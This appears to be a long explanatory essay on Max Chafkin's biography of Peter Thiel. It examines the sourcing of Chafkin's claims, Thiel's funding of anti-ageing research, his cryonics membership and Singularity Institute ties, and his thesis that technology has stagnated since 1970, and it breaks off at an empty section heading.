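# Max Chafkin on Peter Thiel's transhumanism, life extension and stagnation thesis

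## Who Chafkin is, how he reported on Thiel, and the ideas involved

Max Chafkin is a features editor and technology reporter at Bloomberg Businessweek. Penguin Press published his critical biography of the investor Peter Thiel, *The Contrarian: Peter Thiel and Silicon Valley's Pursuit of Power*, in September 2021. Its parent publisher, Penguin Random House, bills it as the first major biography of Thiel. Thiel has spent part of his fortune on efforts to defeat ageing and has supported an institute concerned with superhuman machine intelligence. He has argued for years that technology outside computing has stalled, and he backed Donald Trump in 2016, when almost nobody else of his standing in Silicon Valley did. Chafkin tries to explain how one person came to do all this and what it has meant for the technology industry.

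Thiel was born in Frankfurt in 1967, grew up mostly in California and went to Stanford, where he co-founded a conservative student paper, the Stanford Review. In 1998 he invested in a start-up run by the programmer Max Levchin and soon became its chief executive. Its product was PayPal, and eBay bought the company in 2002 for $1.5 billion (Anna Wiener, *What is it about Peter Thiel?*, The New Yorker, 2021). In 2004 he became the first outside investor in Facebook. He also co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company whose customers include intelligence agencies and the US military, and in 2005 he set up Founders Fund, a venture-capital firm that said it wanted to back riskier companies than its rivals did.

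Chafkin started out at Inc., a magazine for entrepreneurs, where he got the technology beat around 2005 because he was young and his older colleagues considered it a sideshow. He first spoke to Thiel in 2007 or 2008, in a quick interview for a profile of Elon Musk, whose electric-car company hardly anyone took seriously at the time. He met Thiel only a handful of times in the years that followed, he says in Bloomberg's podcast interview *Max Chafkin on the Social Good of Tech Companies* (2021). By the time he began the book, there were two stock portrayals of Thiel, as a villainous right-wing billionaire and as a libertarian hero out of an Ayn Rand novel, and Chafkin wanted to complicate both.

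### How Chafkin reported the book

Chafkin approached Thiel's old friends and classmates, and anyone else he could find who had worked at Thiel's companies or knew him well. According to the Kirkus Reviews review of *The Contrarian*, there were more than 150 of these people, and many insisted on anonymity because they feared Thiel's retribution.

They had some reason to. In 2007 Gawker Media, a publisher of news and gossip blogs, ran a post that identified Thiel as gay, and he later secretly put about $10 million into a legal campaign against the company. One of the cases he paid for was the wrestler Hulk Hogan's suit over a sex tape. A Florida jury awarded Hogan $140 million in 2016, and Gawker went bankrupt. In the WhoWhatWhy podcast interview *Peter Thiel Is the New Koch*, Chafkin argues that the case discouraged sources as well as reporters. Others kept quiet out of loyalty. The early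 PayPal executives, whom the press calls the PayPal mafia, still invest in one another's companies and share employees, and they generally don't talk to journalists.

Thiel gave no on-the-record interview. In Amanpour and Company's *Max Chafkin Talks New Peter Thiel Biography "The Contrarian"* (2021), Chafkin says he had one off-the-record meeting with Thiel after a lot of back and forth with his publicists. He told Bloomberg that Thiel was "very guarded" at that meeting. Thiel neither helped with the book nor tried to stop it. Kirkus Reviews lists "interviews with Thiel" among the book's sources, which seems to conflict with this account; perhaps the reviewer was counting the short conversations from Chafkin's magazine years. For Thiel's own views, Chafkin relied on what Alta Journal calls a rich paper trail, which includes Stanford Review articles and lectures going back decades.

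Chafkin also sent Thiel's team items to check, and some of the replies have been published. Chafkin writes that Thiel, as a student, told peers on at least two occasions that their concern about apartheid was overblown. According to The New Republic, the book includes a spokesperson's statement that Thiel had "no recollection of a stranger demanding his views on apartheid" and never supported it. Wiener's essay includes more denials, most of them in brackets after the disputed claim. In it, Thiel denies that his parents were Evangelical or Republican, that he quit PayPal around the market crash of 2000, and that he later threatened to leave unless the board gave him more equity. He says Palantir used no PayPal tools, and he rejects Chafkin's description of its early product as "effectively useless". He also denies holding any of the views that Chafkin connects with neoreaction, an anti-democratic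 movement around the blogger Curtis Yarvin whose followers want the state run like a company under one executive.

Most of that list concerns private conversations, beliefs or judgements of quality. The same essay reports that Thiel gave money to two anti-ageing organisations, the SENS Research Foundation and the Methuselah Foundation, and includes no denial of this.

Recipients, companies and audiences can generally confirm Thiel's grants, investments and speeches without his cooperation, and the speeches are often recorded. His reasons are harder to confirm. Nobody disputes that the Thiel Fellowship, which he launched in 2011, offered young people $100,000 to skip college and start something. But one of its administrators says Thiel created it to distract attention from his unflattering portrayal in the film *The Social Network*. The Los Angeles Times' *Does billionaire contrarian Peter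 Thiel contain multitudes?* (2021) repeats this story from Chafkin's book. It may well be true, but it is one person's account of what another was thinking.

Palantir won more than a billion dollars in government contracts in the years after Thiel backed Trump. Chafkin thinks access to the White House helped, but he admitted to WhoWhatWhy that "you can't draw a straight line" from that access to the contracts, because nobody outside knows how officials made the purchasing decisions.

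A quotation from Thiel is good evidence of what he chose to tell a particular audience, but weaker evidence of what he does or believes. The Los Angeles Times reviewer had once asked him about human growth hormone, which some people take in the hope of slowing ageing, and Thiel said he was curious about it but didn't use it. After publishing the story, the reviewer came across a television interview in which Thiel described taking it every day.

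In the book's introduction, Chafkin sets out to understand someone who got rich "in part by being inscrutable". He told Vator, a site that covers start-ups, that after 150 interviews he still could not say whether Thiel has a defined ideology or simply follows profit. He told WhoWhatWhy, a little differently, that Thiel's business and ideology reinforce each other and that nobody should try to separate them. If the two are inseparable, nobody can tell from a single donation which one motivated it. In *What makes a tech mogul*, a New York Times review, Szalai (2021) praises Chafkin's diligence and is struck by how much of a mystery Thiel remains.

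### Four ideas

Four ideas keep turning up in what Thiel funds and says. They are easy to run together, and they don't imply one another.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Thiel has signed up for cryonic preservation, the freezing of his body after he dies in the hope that later medicine can revive him. He confirmed this on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast, and Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying, "I think of it more as an ideological statement." He doesn't necessarily expect it to work, but he objects to resignation. He said that people should either conquer death or find out why they can't, and that "we haven't even tried." In Philosophy for Life's *On Peter Thiel, radical life extension, and the state*, he says that what transhumanists offer will look more like a cure for cancer than a magic pill for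 living forever.

Radical life extension is research that aims to slow, stop or reverse ageing so that people can live far beyond today's maximum lifespan. Friend (2025), in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, writes about people who hope to add decades and others who hope to live indefinitely. One of the early Thiel fellows, a 17-year-old, wanted to add three hundred years to the average human lifespan, according to *Competition is for losers*, David Runciman's review of Chafkin's book in the London Review of Books. Many biologists study ageing without wanting to abolish death, so funding an ageing laboratory doesn't by itself make the donor a transhumanist.

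The singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines smarter than people make technological change too fast to foresee. The idea that it will happen is a forecast, while transhumanism is a view about what people ought to do, and a person can hold either without the other. Thiel is linked to the idea through the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose board he had joined by 2006. That year Valleywag, Gawker's Silicon Valley blog, mocked him for investing in "weird dreams of a super-intelligent race".

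The stagnation thesis is Thiel's claim that progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. He refers to computing and communications as "bits", and to energy, transport, medicine and other physical technology as "atoms". The best-known example is a talk he gave in 2012 at Facebook, which had invited him to encourage the staff soon after the company went public and its share price fell. "My generation was promised colonies on the moon," he told them. "Instead, we got Facebook." He also regularly complains that nuclear power fell out of favour and that the fight against cancer is taking too long. His remark about death is likewise a complaint that people stopped trying.

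The singularity and the stagnation thesis look odd together. A believer in the singularity expects change to become too fast to follow, while Thiel complains that it has been too slow for half a century. The two ideas can be compatible if a society has to choose and fund fast progress, but that has to be argued and can't be inferred from Thiel's place on an institute's board.

### Chafkin's main claim

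The central claim of *The Contrarian* is about Thiel's influence more than his beliefs. Chafkin holds him responsible for creating the ideology that has come to define Silicon Valley, which is that people should pursue technological progress relentlessly, "with little, if any, regard for potential costs or dangers to society".

The case begins at PayPal, which paid ten dollars to every new user and ten more for every new user referred. It had not registered as a bank and did not collect information about its customers, so people could use it for pornography and gambling payments that many banks and card companies would not support (PayPal later banned these). Levchin wrote a program that contacted sellers on eBay, expressed interest in their goods and asked them to accept PayPal. The number of users rose quickly. People in the industry later called such methods growth hacking. In The Carey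 Nieuwhof Leadership Podcast's *CNLP 473* (2022), Chafkin sums up the attitude as growing as fast as possible, "norms and ethics and so on be damned".

Chafkin argues that the method spread from there. Thiel helped set up the share structure that lets Mark Zuckerberg control Facebook without owning most of it, and he encouraged Zuckerberg to expand as quickly as he could. In his business book *Zero to One* (2014), Thiel told founders to aim for monopoly. The attitude to rules strikes Chafkin as new. Businesses have always broken some rules, but as Chafkin describes Thiel's view, breaking them is good in itself because that is how progress happens.

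Chafkin is less critical of the playbook than the book's central sentence might suggest. He told Nieuwhof that it isn't inherently bad, and that most people would forgive a tiny company for cutting corners. He worries about larger companies doing the same, since Uber used investors' billions to break the law in cities around the world and Facebook has three billion users. He agrees with Thiel that networks tend to end up with a single winner, and concludes that competition may need new technology or new kinds of regulation to survive.

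Chafkin's book gives Thiel outright credit, or blame, for shaping Silicon Valley and its ideology. In conversation, Chafkin spreads the responsibility more widely. He calls Thiel one of "a very small handful" of people who made Silicon Valley what it is, and says he helped build the ideology "with Zuckerberg and others". This weaker claim is easier to defend, because the PayPal alumni did start or fund a great many companies, and anyone can trace those connections. To show that the industry would have turned out differently without Thiel, Chafkin would need evidence about people who never dealt with him, but he mostly interviewed people who had.

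The argument also conflates growth with progress. Most of the examples Chafkin gives in interviews are of companies in payments, social media and taxis that grew quickly by bending rules. Thiel told Facebook's own employees that his generation got this sort of thing instead of progress. A reader who takes the moon-colonies line at face value could agree with nearly everything Chafkin reports about Facebook and still doubt that it should be called relentless technological progress.

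### The futurist who backed Trump

In the summer of 2016, Thiel endorsed Trump in a prime-time speech at the Republican National Convention, shortly before Trump spoke. The speech got Chafkin interested enough to write a book. He told Nieuwhof that "it was crazy" to people who covered technology and to many of Thiel's friends. Thiel wanted the future to come sooner, while Trump was promising to return things to how they had been.

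Chafkin was still asking in December 2021 how Thiel, "a futurist who happens to be gay, who happens to be an immigrant", and who has two Stanford degrees, could support Donald Trump, a "reactionary, anti-tech" man from New York. He raised the question with Taylor Owen in Big Tech's *How Peter Thiel's Contrarianism Shaped Silicon Valley* (2021). By "reactionary" he meant that Trump's campaign looked backwards and took a hard line on immigration. He called Trump "anti-tech" because, as Chafkin told WhoWhatWhy, Trump bragged about not using technology.

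Thiel's endorsement of Trump in 2016 is less puzzling given his stated view that technological progress had slowed. To him, a promise to go back might sound like a promise to resume that progress. Chafkin told Alta Journal that "back to the future", a phrase Thiel likes to use, is the "tech version of MAGA". But when WhoWhatWhy's host asked how Thiel's cultural conservatism fitted in with Silicon Valley, Chafkin gave a reason for the endorsement that had nothing to do with technology. Thiel had been railing against political correctness since his student days, and Trump was willing to "say the unsayable".

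## Life extension and the singularity, from 2004

Thiel started paying for research on ageing twelve years before he endorsed Trump. In 2004, newly rich from the sale of PayPal, he gave a dinner in San Francisco to collect ideas for doing good with his money. The Week's *How Silicon Valley's billionaires are trying to defy death*, an excerpt from a Washington Post article, describes the evening. The guests included Larry Page of Google; Cynthia Kenyon, a molecular biologist who had doubled a roundworm's lifespan by switching off one gene; and Aubrey de Grey, an Englishman who had moved from computer science to theories of ageing. Thiel's friend Sonia Arrison, who wrote a book about living past 100, had introduced him to the scientists. They talked about chocolate, freezing bodies and uploading memories, and kept coming back to whether death was inevitable. Several guests doubted that anyone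 could abolish it, but they agreed that living to 150 was a worthy goal. Within a few months Thiel had written cheques to Kenyon and de Grey.

A much better documented gift followed in September 2006, when Thiel pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation. De Grey had co-founded this non-profit in Springfield, Virginia, with a local man, David Gobel, and it offered a prize to scientists who could make mice live longer. According to *Peter Thiel Gives Us All a $6 Million Challenge*, a post on Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for such research, Thiel would give $500,000 over three years for pilot projects. He would also add 50 cents to every dollar that other people gave to de Grey's research before the end of 2009, up to $3 million, so he owed the full amount only if others gave $6 million. Connection Newspapers' *Gobel, de Grey* reported that the pledge brought the foundation's funds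 to nearly $4 million, but that figure included the matching money before others had made the donations it depended on.

Thiel also gave to the SENS Research Foundation, a separate charity for de Grey's programme. It ran on about $4 million a year, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and de Grey thought it should have had $4 billion. De Grey put in $13 million of his own money, most of what he inherited from his mother. The mouse prize had four winners but had led to no treatment for people when The Atlantic published *Peter Thiel Is Taking a Break From Democracy* in 2023.

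### What de Grey proposed

SENS stands for "strategies for engineered negligible senescence". Senescence is the decline that comes with age, and the aim is to make it too small to matter.

De Grey starts from the idea that the body damages itself just by working normally. The damage builds up for decades without doing much harm, until there is enough to make people ill. De Grey wants to remove it every so often, before it reaches that point, much as a mechanic can keep an old car on the road without redesigning the engine. Slowing the chemistry that causes the damage would be hard, because that chemistry is very complicated and also keeps people alive. Treating only the illnesses would let the damage go on accumulating.

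He counts seven kinds of damage, each with its own repair:

- Some tissues lose cells and don't replace them. Stem cells could fill the gaps.
- Some worn-out cells refuse to die. Drugs could kill them.
- Cancerous cells divide without limit. De Grey would take away their ability to rebuild the ends of their chromosomes, which they need in order to keep dividing.
- Waste collects inside cells, where extra enzymes might digest it.
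- Waste also collects between cells, where the immune system might clear it.
- Mutations build up in the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. Backup copies of their genes in the cell nucleus could take over.
- Chemical bonds stiffen the proteins that hold tissue together, for example in artery walls. Drugs could cut the bonds.

None of this has to work perfectly at first, because early repairs would keep patients alive long enough to get better ones. De Grey calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "escape velocity". A woman of 60, for example, might expect to live 25 more years. Each year that passes uses up one of them. If medicine adds back a fifth of a year every year, she lives about 31 more years. If it adds back nine-tenths, she lives 250 more. If it adds back a full year, her remaining time never shrinks, and if it adds more than that, her remaining time grows.

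She could still die in an accident. If her risk of death stayed at one in a thousand a year, roughly that of a young American adult, she would live another thousand years on average. De Grey predicted that science would soon let somebody live that long.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the rate of progress. Raising the rate from zero to a fifth of a year per year adds six years, while raising it from nine-tenths of a year to a full year, which is escape velocity, turns 250 years into no limit. Medicine would also have to keep up that pace permanently. Philosophy for Life notes that life expectancy doubled in the twentieth century and raises the question of whether it could double again. But much of that gain came from fewer children dying of infections, which doesn't help the woman of 60.

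Supporters thought money was the main obstacle. Fight Aging!'s *Peter Thiel on Longevity Research and the Defeat of Aging* (2015) put the cost of a first working set of treatments in old mice at 1 to 2 per cent of the Apollo programme's budget. But Preston Estep, a gerontologist at Harvard Medical School's Personal Genome Project, told the Washington Post that some of what technology billionaires were funding was "pseudoscience" and that "nobody takes it seriously". The article doesn't name the projects he meant.

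### The Singularity Institute and Halcyon Molecular

The Singularity Institute, whose board Thiel had joined by 2006, expected computers to become smarter than people and wanted to make sure they would be friendly. In September 2007 Thiel gave a party for about a hundred people at his house to launch the institute's second annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Between sessions he gave an interview to the libertarian magazine Reason, published as *'Technology Is at the Center'*.

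He was less certain than the institute. "I'm not saying it's going to happen," he said of the singularity, but he thought the potential existed. He said it might come through computers, biotechnology or changes to human beings. If computer chips stopped improving tomorrow, he said, artificial intelligence might be centuries away. He added that nobody in the early twentieth century could have put a number on the chance of a communist revolution either, but people would still have been wise to worry about it.

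Thiel said he gave to causes that would benefit everybody but were too slow for companies and too odd for governments and universities. He meant projects that would take 20 to 40 years, such as the institute and life extension. Reason gives the size of his Methuselah pledge but no figure for the institute.

He also thought that people in free countries should "hit the accelerator really hard", because if they held back, worse people would build the dangerous technologies first. This is surprising from a backer of an institute that worried about superhuman machines, but it makes sense if he saw the institute's work as a way to guide the technology rather than slow it. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

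The 2009 summit brought Thiel's two causes together on a panel, where he sat with de Grey and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, whom Thiel later attacked in public. A writer for The New Atlantis in the audience found Yudkowsky condescending and Thiel easily the most charming. Thiel said that he had always wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he found out about the singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Asked what they would work on otherwise, de Grey chose existential risks other than ageing, and Thiel said he would study competition, which could "crush people". When de Grey recommended embarrassing people who defend ageing, Thiel disagreed, saying that they might have deep-seated reasons for their beliefs and that he preferred to explain.

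Founders Fund made one of its earliest investments in Halcyon Molecular, a start-up that hoped to defeat ageing through better technology for reading genomes. Mollman (2023) reports in *Billionaire Peter Thiel says he's signed up to be cryogenically preserved* that the company quietly went bankrupt in 2012. In 2015, Thiel told the Washington Post that ageing research "doesn't always lend itself to being a great for-profit business".

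Chafkin didn't uncover much of this. The terms of the 2006 pledge had been public for fifteen years when his book came out. The presenter of Amanpour and Company introduced him by saying that the book covers Thiel's "quest to live forever" and the millions he had put into life extension, but Chafkin didn't raise the subject in the conversation. Wiener mentions Halcyon, the institute and both anti-ageing foundations in her essay on the book, without citing Chafkin for any of them. Reviewers do credit him with a portrait of a man who, as the Los Angeles Times puts it, "covets God-like immortality".

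### The cowhide rug

Chafkin recounts that when Thiel was three, he asked his father, Klaus, about a rug in their home, and Klaus explained that it was cowhide. "Death happens to all animals. All people," Klaus said, adding that he and Peter would die one day too. The New Republic, which quotes the exchange, notes that the book covers Thiel's childhood in only a few pages, but that they give armchair psychoanalysts plenty of material.

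The New York Times Book Review, quoted on Penguin Random House's page for the book, admired Chafkin's evocation of Thiel's "galactic fear" of liberals, the US government and death. The review excerpted in RealClearBooks' *The Rise of Peter Thiel* calls the rug an epiphany and compares it with the story of a repentant white supremacist, whose mother told him over a burger when he was five that everything living dies. The man was terrified of death from then on and hid the fear behind a swagger.

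The resemblance mostly shows how little the scene can explain. Both boys heard much the same thing about death from a parent, but one became a white supremacist and the other put money into a prize for extending the lives of mice. Nearly every child learns about death, and almost none take either path.

Cohen (2017) told this story four years before Chafkin, in *The Libertarian Logic of Peter Thiel*, and wrote that Thiel himself traces his preoccupation with death to that day. This helps Chafkin because it means the link isn't just something a biographer invented, although Thiel was describing as an adult something that happened when he was three. UnHerd's *How Peter Thiel became a scapegoat* (2021) accused Chafkin of mixing "pop psychology" with school gossip, but that complaint was about explaining Thiel's politics by childhood bullying, and it has less force against a story that Thiel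 tells about himself.

He has also accepted a different origin story. In 2011 George Packer profiled Thiel for The New Yorker and concluded, in a passage Wiener quotes, that Thiel wanted to live forever because such fantasies had "filled his childhood imagination", along with escapes to outer space and robots that could discuss Tolkien. When The Atlantic's interviewer asked whether the dream went back to *The Lord of the Rings*, Thiel perked up and said yes. He explained that the main difference between Tolkien's elves and people is that elves are "humans that don't die". The rug and the elves may both have mattered, or Thiel may readily agree when someone suggests a good origin story.

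In 2007 Thiel justified his spending on life extension by saying that the field was underfunded and might benefit people one or two hundred years later, so it would be a mistake to see his interest in "too narrowly selfish a way". In 2015 he complained that the US National Institutes of Health spent almost nothing on real anti-ageing research and that its committees favoured safe proposals from people who were good at writing them. He preferred the early days of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, when "a guy running it" simply gave out the money. He told the theologian N. T. Wright that the part of Christianity he believed most strongly was that death is evil and people should fight it.

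Fear may also have motivated Thiel. He told the Washington Post that he had always had a "really strong sense that death was a terrible, terrible thing", and he has looked after his own survival as well as that of future generations. In 2007 he expected to live to between 100 and 120. By 2023 he was on a Paleo diet, had a trainer and took metformin, a diabetes drug, because he thought it reduced the risk of cancer.

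But he hasn't spent as if death terrified him. The Atlantic says he has put "enormous sums" into escaping death, but the 2006 pledge came to $3.5 million at most. He later spent about $10 million on the Gawker lawsuits and more than $10 million on each of two Senate candidates in 2022. The comparison is a little unfair, since he was much less rich in 2006 and gave millions more to other researchers, including some trying to grow bone from stem cells and cool organs for storage. Still, Thiel himself told The Atlantic, "I should be investing way more money into this stuff."

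### Cryonics

Thiel's plan to have his body frozen is a better test of his motives, because it has no obvious benefit for anybody else. He heard the pitch in 1999 or 2000, when he and Max Levchin went to a party in Palo Alto for the Alcor Life Extension Foundation. Levchin found it morbid and was eager to leave, but Thiel signed up.

Alcor's procedure depends on speed. As soon as a doctor declares Thiel dead, a waiting team should restart his breathing and circulation by machine to protect his brain, cool him in ice water and replace his blood with a preservative. He should ideally be in an operating room in Scottsdale, Arizona, within the hour, where surgeons would add chemicals that limit damage from the cold. Alcor would then store him at minus 196 degrees Celsius until somebody worked out how to revive him. Clive Coen, a neuroscientist at King's College London, has called cryonics "a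 hopeless aspiration that reveals an appalling ignorance of biology".

In May 2023, Thiel described his cryonics membership as an ideological statement. When Bari Weiss asked whether he had signed up anyone he loved, he replied, "I'm not convinced it works." Later that year he told The Atlantic that he didn't know where the contracts were. He said the people around him would need to know whom to call, but he hadn't told them. He also hadn't thought about whether his husband might join him.

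A man who was relying on Alcor to save him would surely have found the paperwork, so the episode fits Thiel's explanation better than the galactic fear. He didn't invent that explanation in 2023, since he had already listed the inevitability of death among the ideologies he opposed in a 2009 essay. But the episode doesn't rule out fear, because frightened people also avoid things. Thiel has said that most people both accept death and deny it, and that the combination "converges to doing nothing", which fairly describes how he handled his own contracts.

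### Young blood

Many people know that Thiel is interested in the blood of the young. The story began with parabiosis, in which researchers join an old mouse to a young one so that they share a circulation. In 2005 a Stanford team that included Irina Conboy and Thomas Rando found that old mice joined in this way healed injured muscle better. But the old mouse also has the use of a young liver and young kidneys, and its own blood is diluted, so a transfusion of young blood wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

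The evidence in people is much weaker. A Stanford trial published in 2019 gave plasma from young donors to 18 patients with Alzheimer's disease. The infusions appeared safe, but the patients did no better on tests of thinking. The same year, the US Food and Drug Administration warned that young plasma had no proven benefit against ageing. Ambrosia, one of the companies selling it, stopped its treatments after the warning.

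In August 2016 Jeff Bercovici reported in Inc. that Thiel had repeatedly expressed interest in young blood, and that Jason Camm, the chief medical officer of Thiel Capital, had contacted Ambrosia's founder, Jesse Karmazin. The following year Karmazin denied any such contact, and TechCrunch published his claim that Bercovici had made it up.

Gizmodo's *Someone Is Trying to Discredit the Story of Peter Thiel's Interest* then published emails between Bercovici and Karmazin. On 26 July 2016 Bercovici had written, "you mentioned that Jason Camm from Thiel Capital contacted you", and asked whether Camm was interested as an investor or as a practitioner. Karmazin didn't correct him. He replied that he shouldn't have commented on individuals, calling it "an error on my part". He praised the article after it appeared. TechCrunch added a correction and apologised to Bercovici for not contacting him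 first. When Gizmodo asked Karmazin whether anyone at a Thiel company had pressed him to change his story, he said, "No comment." Thiel and Camm didn't respond to Gizmodo.

Gizmodo concluded that Bercovici had been right. It had reason to welcome that conclusion, since it had belonged to Gawker Media until Thiel's lawsuit bankrupted the company, but the emails are good evidence that Karmazin named Camm to Bercovici. They are weaker evidence that Camm got in touch, because that still depends on the word of Karmazin, who has both claimed and denied it, and they don't show that Thiel asked Camm to do so.

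Later writers described Thiel's interest as something stronger. Cohen wrote in 2017 that Thiel "supports" the treatment. Ball (2021), in *What motivates Peter Thiel apart from the desire for more wealth?*, called him a public advocate of parabiosis, though by the end of Chafkin's book Ball doubted that Thiel meant it. Chafkin notes Thiel's "interest" in such transfusions, according to the Publishers Weekly review.

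When someone asked Thiel about parabiosis at a New York Times event in 2018, he said, "I want to publicly tell you I'm not a vampire." The London Review of Books quotes the line, a joke that doesn't deny an interest in the research. In 2023 he told The Atlantic that he had looked into various "somewhat heterodox things", that parabiosis seemed to slow ageing in mice, and that he wished the science were further along.

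## The claim that technology has stagnated, from 2008

Thiel makes the same complaint about aircraft, power stations and farming. He makes his case most fully in "The End of the Future", an essay published in National Review on 3 October 2011, according to The Stanford Review's *Is it the End of the Future?*. Parloff (2014), in *Peter Thiel disagrees with you*, says he first made the argument in about 2008, while The Harvard Salient (2026), a student magazine that interviewed him, says 2011.

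Neither date is quite right. In September 2007 Thiel was still telling Reason that several technologies were "accelerating very quickly", although he thought government was holding them back. His 2008 essay for the Hoover Institution is mostly about globalisation and financial bubbles. In it he tells technology investors to "return to hard and important problems", but he also writes of an "age of miracle and wonder", which is hard to reconcile with a belief that progress has stalled.

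Thiel made the argument publicly in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, in a talk that The New Atlantis live-blogged. He listed some worries about the singularity and asked for a show of hands. About a tenth of the audience feared killer robots. Nearly a third feared that the singularity would take too long, and people laughed and clapped. Thiel said such a delay might be the most dangerous outcome. American wages had not risen since 1973, after inflation, and he thought the financial crisis was really a technology crisis, because lenders had counted on growth that never came. So he saw no conflict between the singularity and stagnation, because he feared the singularity would come too late to end the stagnation.

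The famous version of the complaint is "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", a dig at Twitter's limit on the length of a post. George Packer's New Yorker profile, *No Death no taxes*, quotes it as the opening of Founders Fund's online manifesto, *What happened to the future?*. The manifesto was online by 23 July 2011, when a user called clay posted a link to it on the programmers' forum Hacker News. People usually credit the line to Thiel, who has been happy to repeat it, but Bruce Gibney's name is at the bottom of the manifesto.

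Gibney's argument is also narrower than Thiel's. He writes that venture capitalists once funded microchips and synthetic insulin but switched in the late 1990s to things like delivering Kit-Kats to offices, after which their returns collapsed. He doesn't object to the internet, and he defends Facebook as a company that solved hard technical problems.

### The evidence

Thiel's essay, which Ngo and Nixon quote at length in a compilation of his statements, reviews progress field by field. Travel got faster for centuries, until Concorde stopped flying in 2003. After inflation, oil cost more in 2011 than in the crisis of 1979–80, and nuclear power never became "too cheap to meter". Grain yields rose by 126 per cent between 1950 and 1980 but by only 47 per cent in the next three decades. In 1970 Congress promised victory over cancer within six years. Life expectancy for American men rose from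 67.1 years in 1970 to 71.8 in 1990 and 75.6 in 2010.

Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. The grain figures show growth falling to less than half its old yearly rate. Ordinary airliners have cruised at about the same speed since the 1960s, and few people ever flew on Concorde, so travel stopped getting faster for most people even earlier than Thiel says. The life-expectancy figures are weak evidence because men gained 4.7 years in the first two decades and 3.8 in the next two, which is a slowdown but hardly stagnation. Later events have undercut the energy section. Thiel called clean technology "energy too expensive to afford" and thought the world might go back to coal, but fracking then brought the price of oil down and solar panels became far cheaper.

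Thiel treats computing as the main exception to stagnation, though he disparages how people use it. In a debate with the investor Marc Andreessen, he said an iPhone has as much computing power as the Apollo missions had, and that people use it to "throw angry birds at pigs" while riding "a subway from the nineteenth century".

Thiel uses wages to measure overall technological progress. Broad progress ought to make people richer. In a passage that appears in Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, he writes that if people aren't getting richer, perhaps there hasn't been much progress. He admits that other factors could offset the gains, and much of the argument with economists is about how large those factors are.

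### Fifty years at each rate

Wang, in *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?*, quotes Thiel's figures for the rise in average American incomes after inflation: 350 per cent between 1932 and 1972, and 22 per cent between 1972 and 2012.

A rise of 350 per cent over 40 years multiplies income by 4.5, which is growth of 3.8 per cent a year. The later rise works out at 0.5 per cent a year. Starting from $10,000, average income would reach about $65,000 after 50 years at the earlier rate, but only about $12,800 at the later one.

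The gap is enormous, but Thiel's choice of dates exaggerates it. His first period starts in 1932, near the bottom of the Great Depression, so he counts the recovery as if it all came from new technology. He isn't consistent about the size of the rise either, since he has also said wages went up sixfold over the same 40 years.

The best economic objection to Thiel's argument is that incomes don't measure productivity. America's output per person roughly doubled between 1972 and 2012. At that pace the $10,000 society reaches about $24,000 after 50 years, much more than $12,800. If output doubled while ordinary pay hardly rose, then a good part of what Thiel blames on technology comes from how the money was distributed.

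A reader of The New Atlantis's blog made the related point in 2009 that wages leave out what employers spend on benefits like health insurance. The reader added that average working hours fell from 1,888 a year in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008, although Thiel had said Americans were working longer.

Others have reached Thiel's conclusion without his choice of dates. The economists Tyler Cowen, in *The Great Stagnation*, and Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, both argue that progress slowed markedly from about 1970. The Scholar's Stage's *Has Technological Progress Stalled?* describes the idea as the starting point for "progress studies", a movement that looks for ways to speed up progress. Thiel's best supporting point concerns scientists' productivity, not wages. He told The Harvard Salient that universities produce about 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, so even if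 science is moving as fast as it did then, the average scientist is getting 99 per cent less done.

Econlib quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who doubts that anybody should want flying cars, since they wouldn't get people around a city any faster. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, and Thiel has partly conceded it ("maybe jet packs are just a bad idea"), but it doesn't address the evidence on grain yields.

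Historians might object more to Thiel's picture of the past. Niall Ferguson, in Newsweek's *The Pessimistic Billionaire*, called Thiel's 2011 essay "darkly powerful". One of the essay's best lines is that a letter from Einstein today "would get lost in the White House mail room". A MetaFilter user quoted it in disbelief, in a reply to beisny's post *a desert, and not in an enchanted forest* (2011). But Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb was delivered in person by Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt. The government then set up a committee that did very little until British scientists showed that a bomb was practical.

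### Why progress slowed, and what follows

Thiel offers two kinds of explanation for stagnation. Perhaps scientists made the easy discoveries first and the rest are harder. Or perhaps people became afraid of risk, and science became bureaucratic and regulated. He prefers the second explanation because it is more hopeful and because he suspects scientists of using the first as an excuse, but neither reason is much evidence for it. His experience investing in nuclear power and biotechnology is better evidence. He says he found plenty of good ideas in those fields, but that regulators made them "wickedly tricky" to carry out.

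Thiel traces the fear of science back to the atomic bomb, which taught people that science could kill them all. He thinks the fear took 25 years to show because a generation of children first had to grow up reading Dr. Seuss instead of Tintin. That places the change around the time of the moon landing in July 1969 and Woodstock three weeks later.

Thiel's main example is nuclear power. The public's turn against it is usually blamed on accidents such as Three Mile Island, but Thiel thinks the turning point was 1974, when India tested a bomb after getting reactor technology from Canada and the United States. He also thinks the real job of America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission is to stop weapons spreading. The theory is ingenious, but Congress set up the commission largely because the previous agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

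Thiel would let people take any safe drug without waiting for a double-blind trial, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. He has invested in psychedelic drug companies, partly because their patients can always tell whether they got the drug, so he has a financial interest in the question. Without controlled trials, it would be much harder to find out which treatments do nothing.

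*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) blames badly aligned institutions and incentives rather than a shortage of ideas. This is a strange rebuttal because it is close to what Thiel thinks.

A growing economy lets politicians give most people a little more each year, but without growth, Thiel says, "people only get ahead by taking from each other". He expects inheritance to matter more than work for people now in their twenties, and resentment to grow with it. His interviewer objected that innovation also causes upheaval because it ruins established businesses, as the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued. Thiel replied that inequality rose only slightly between 1945 and 1968 and much more afterwards, which he described as a correlation.

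### Facebook, Palantir and rockets

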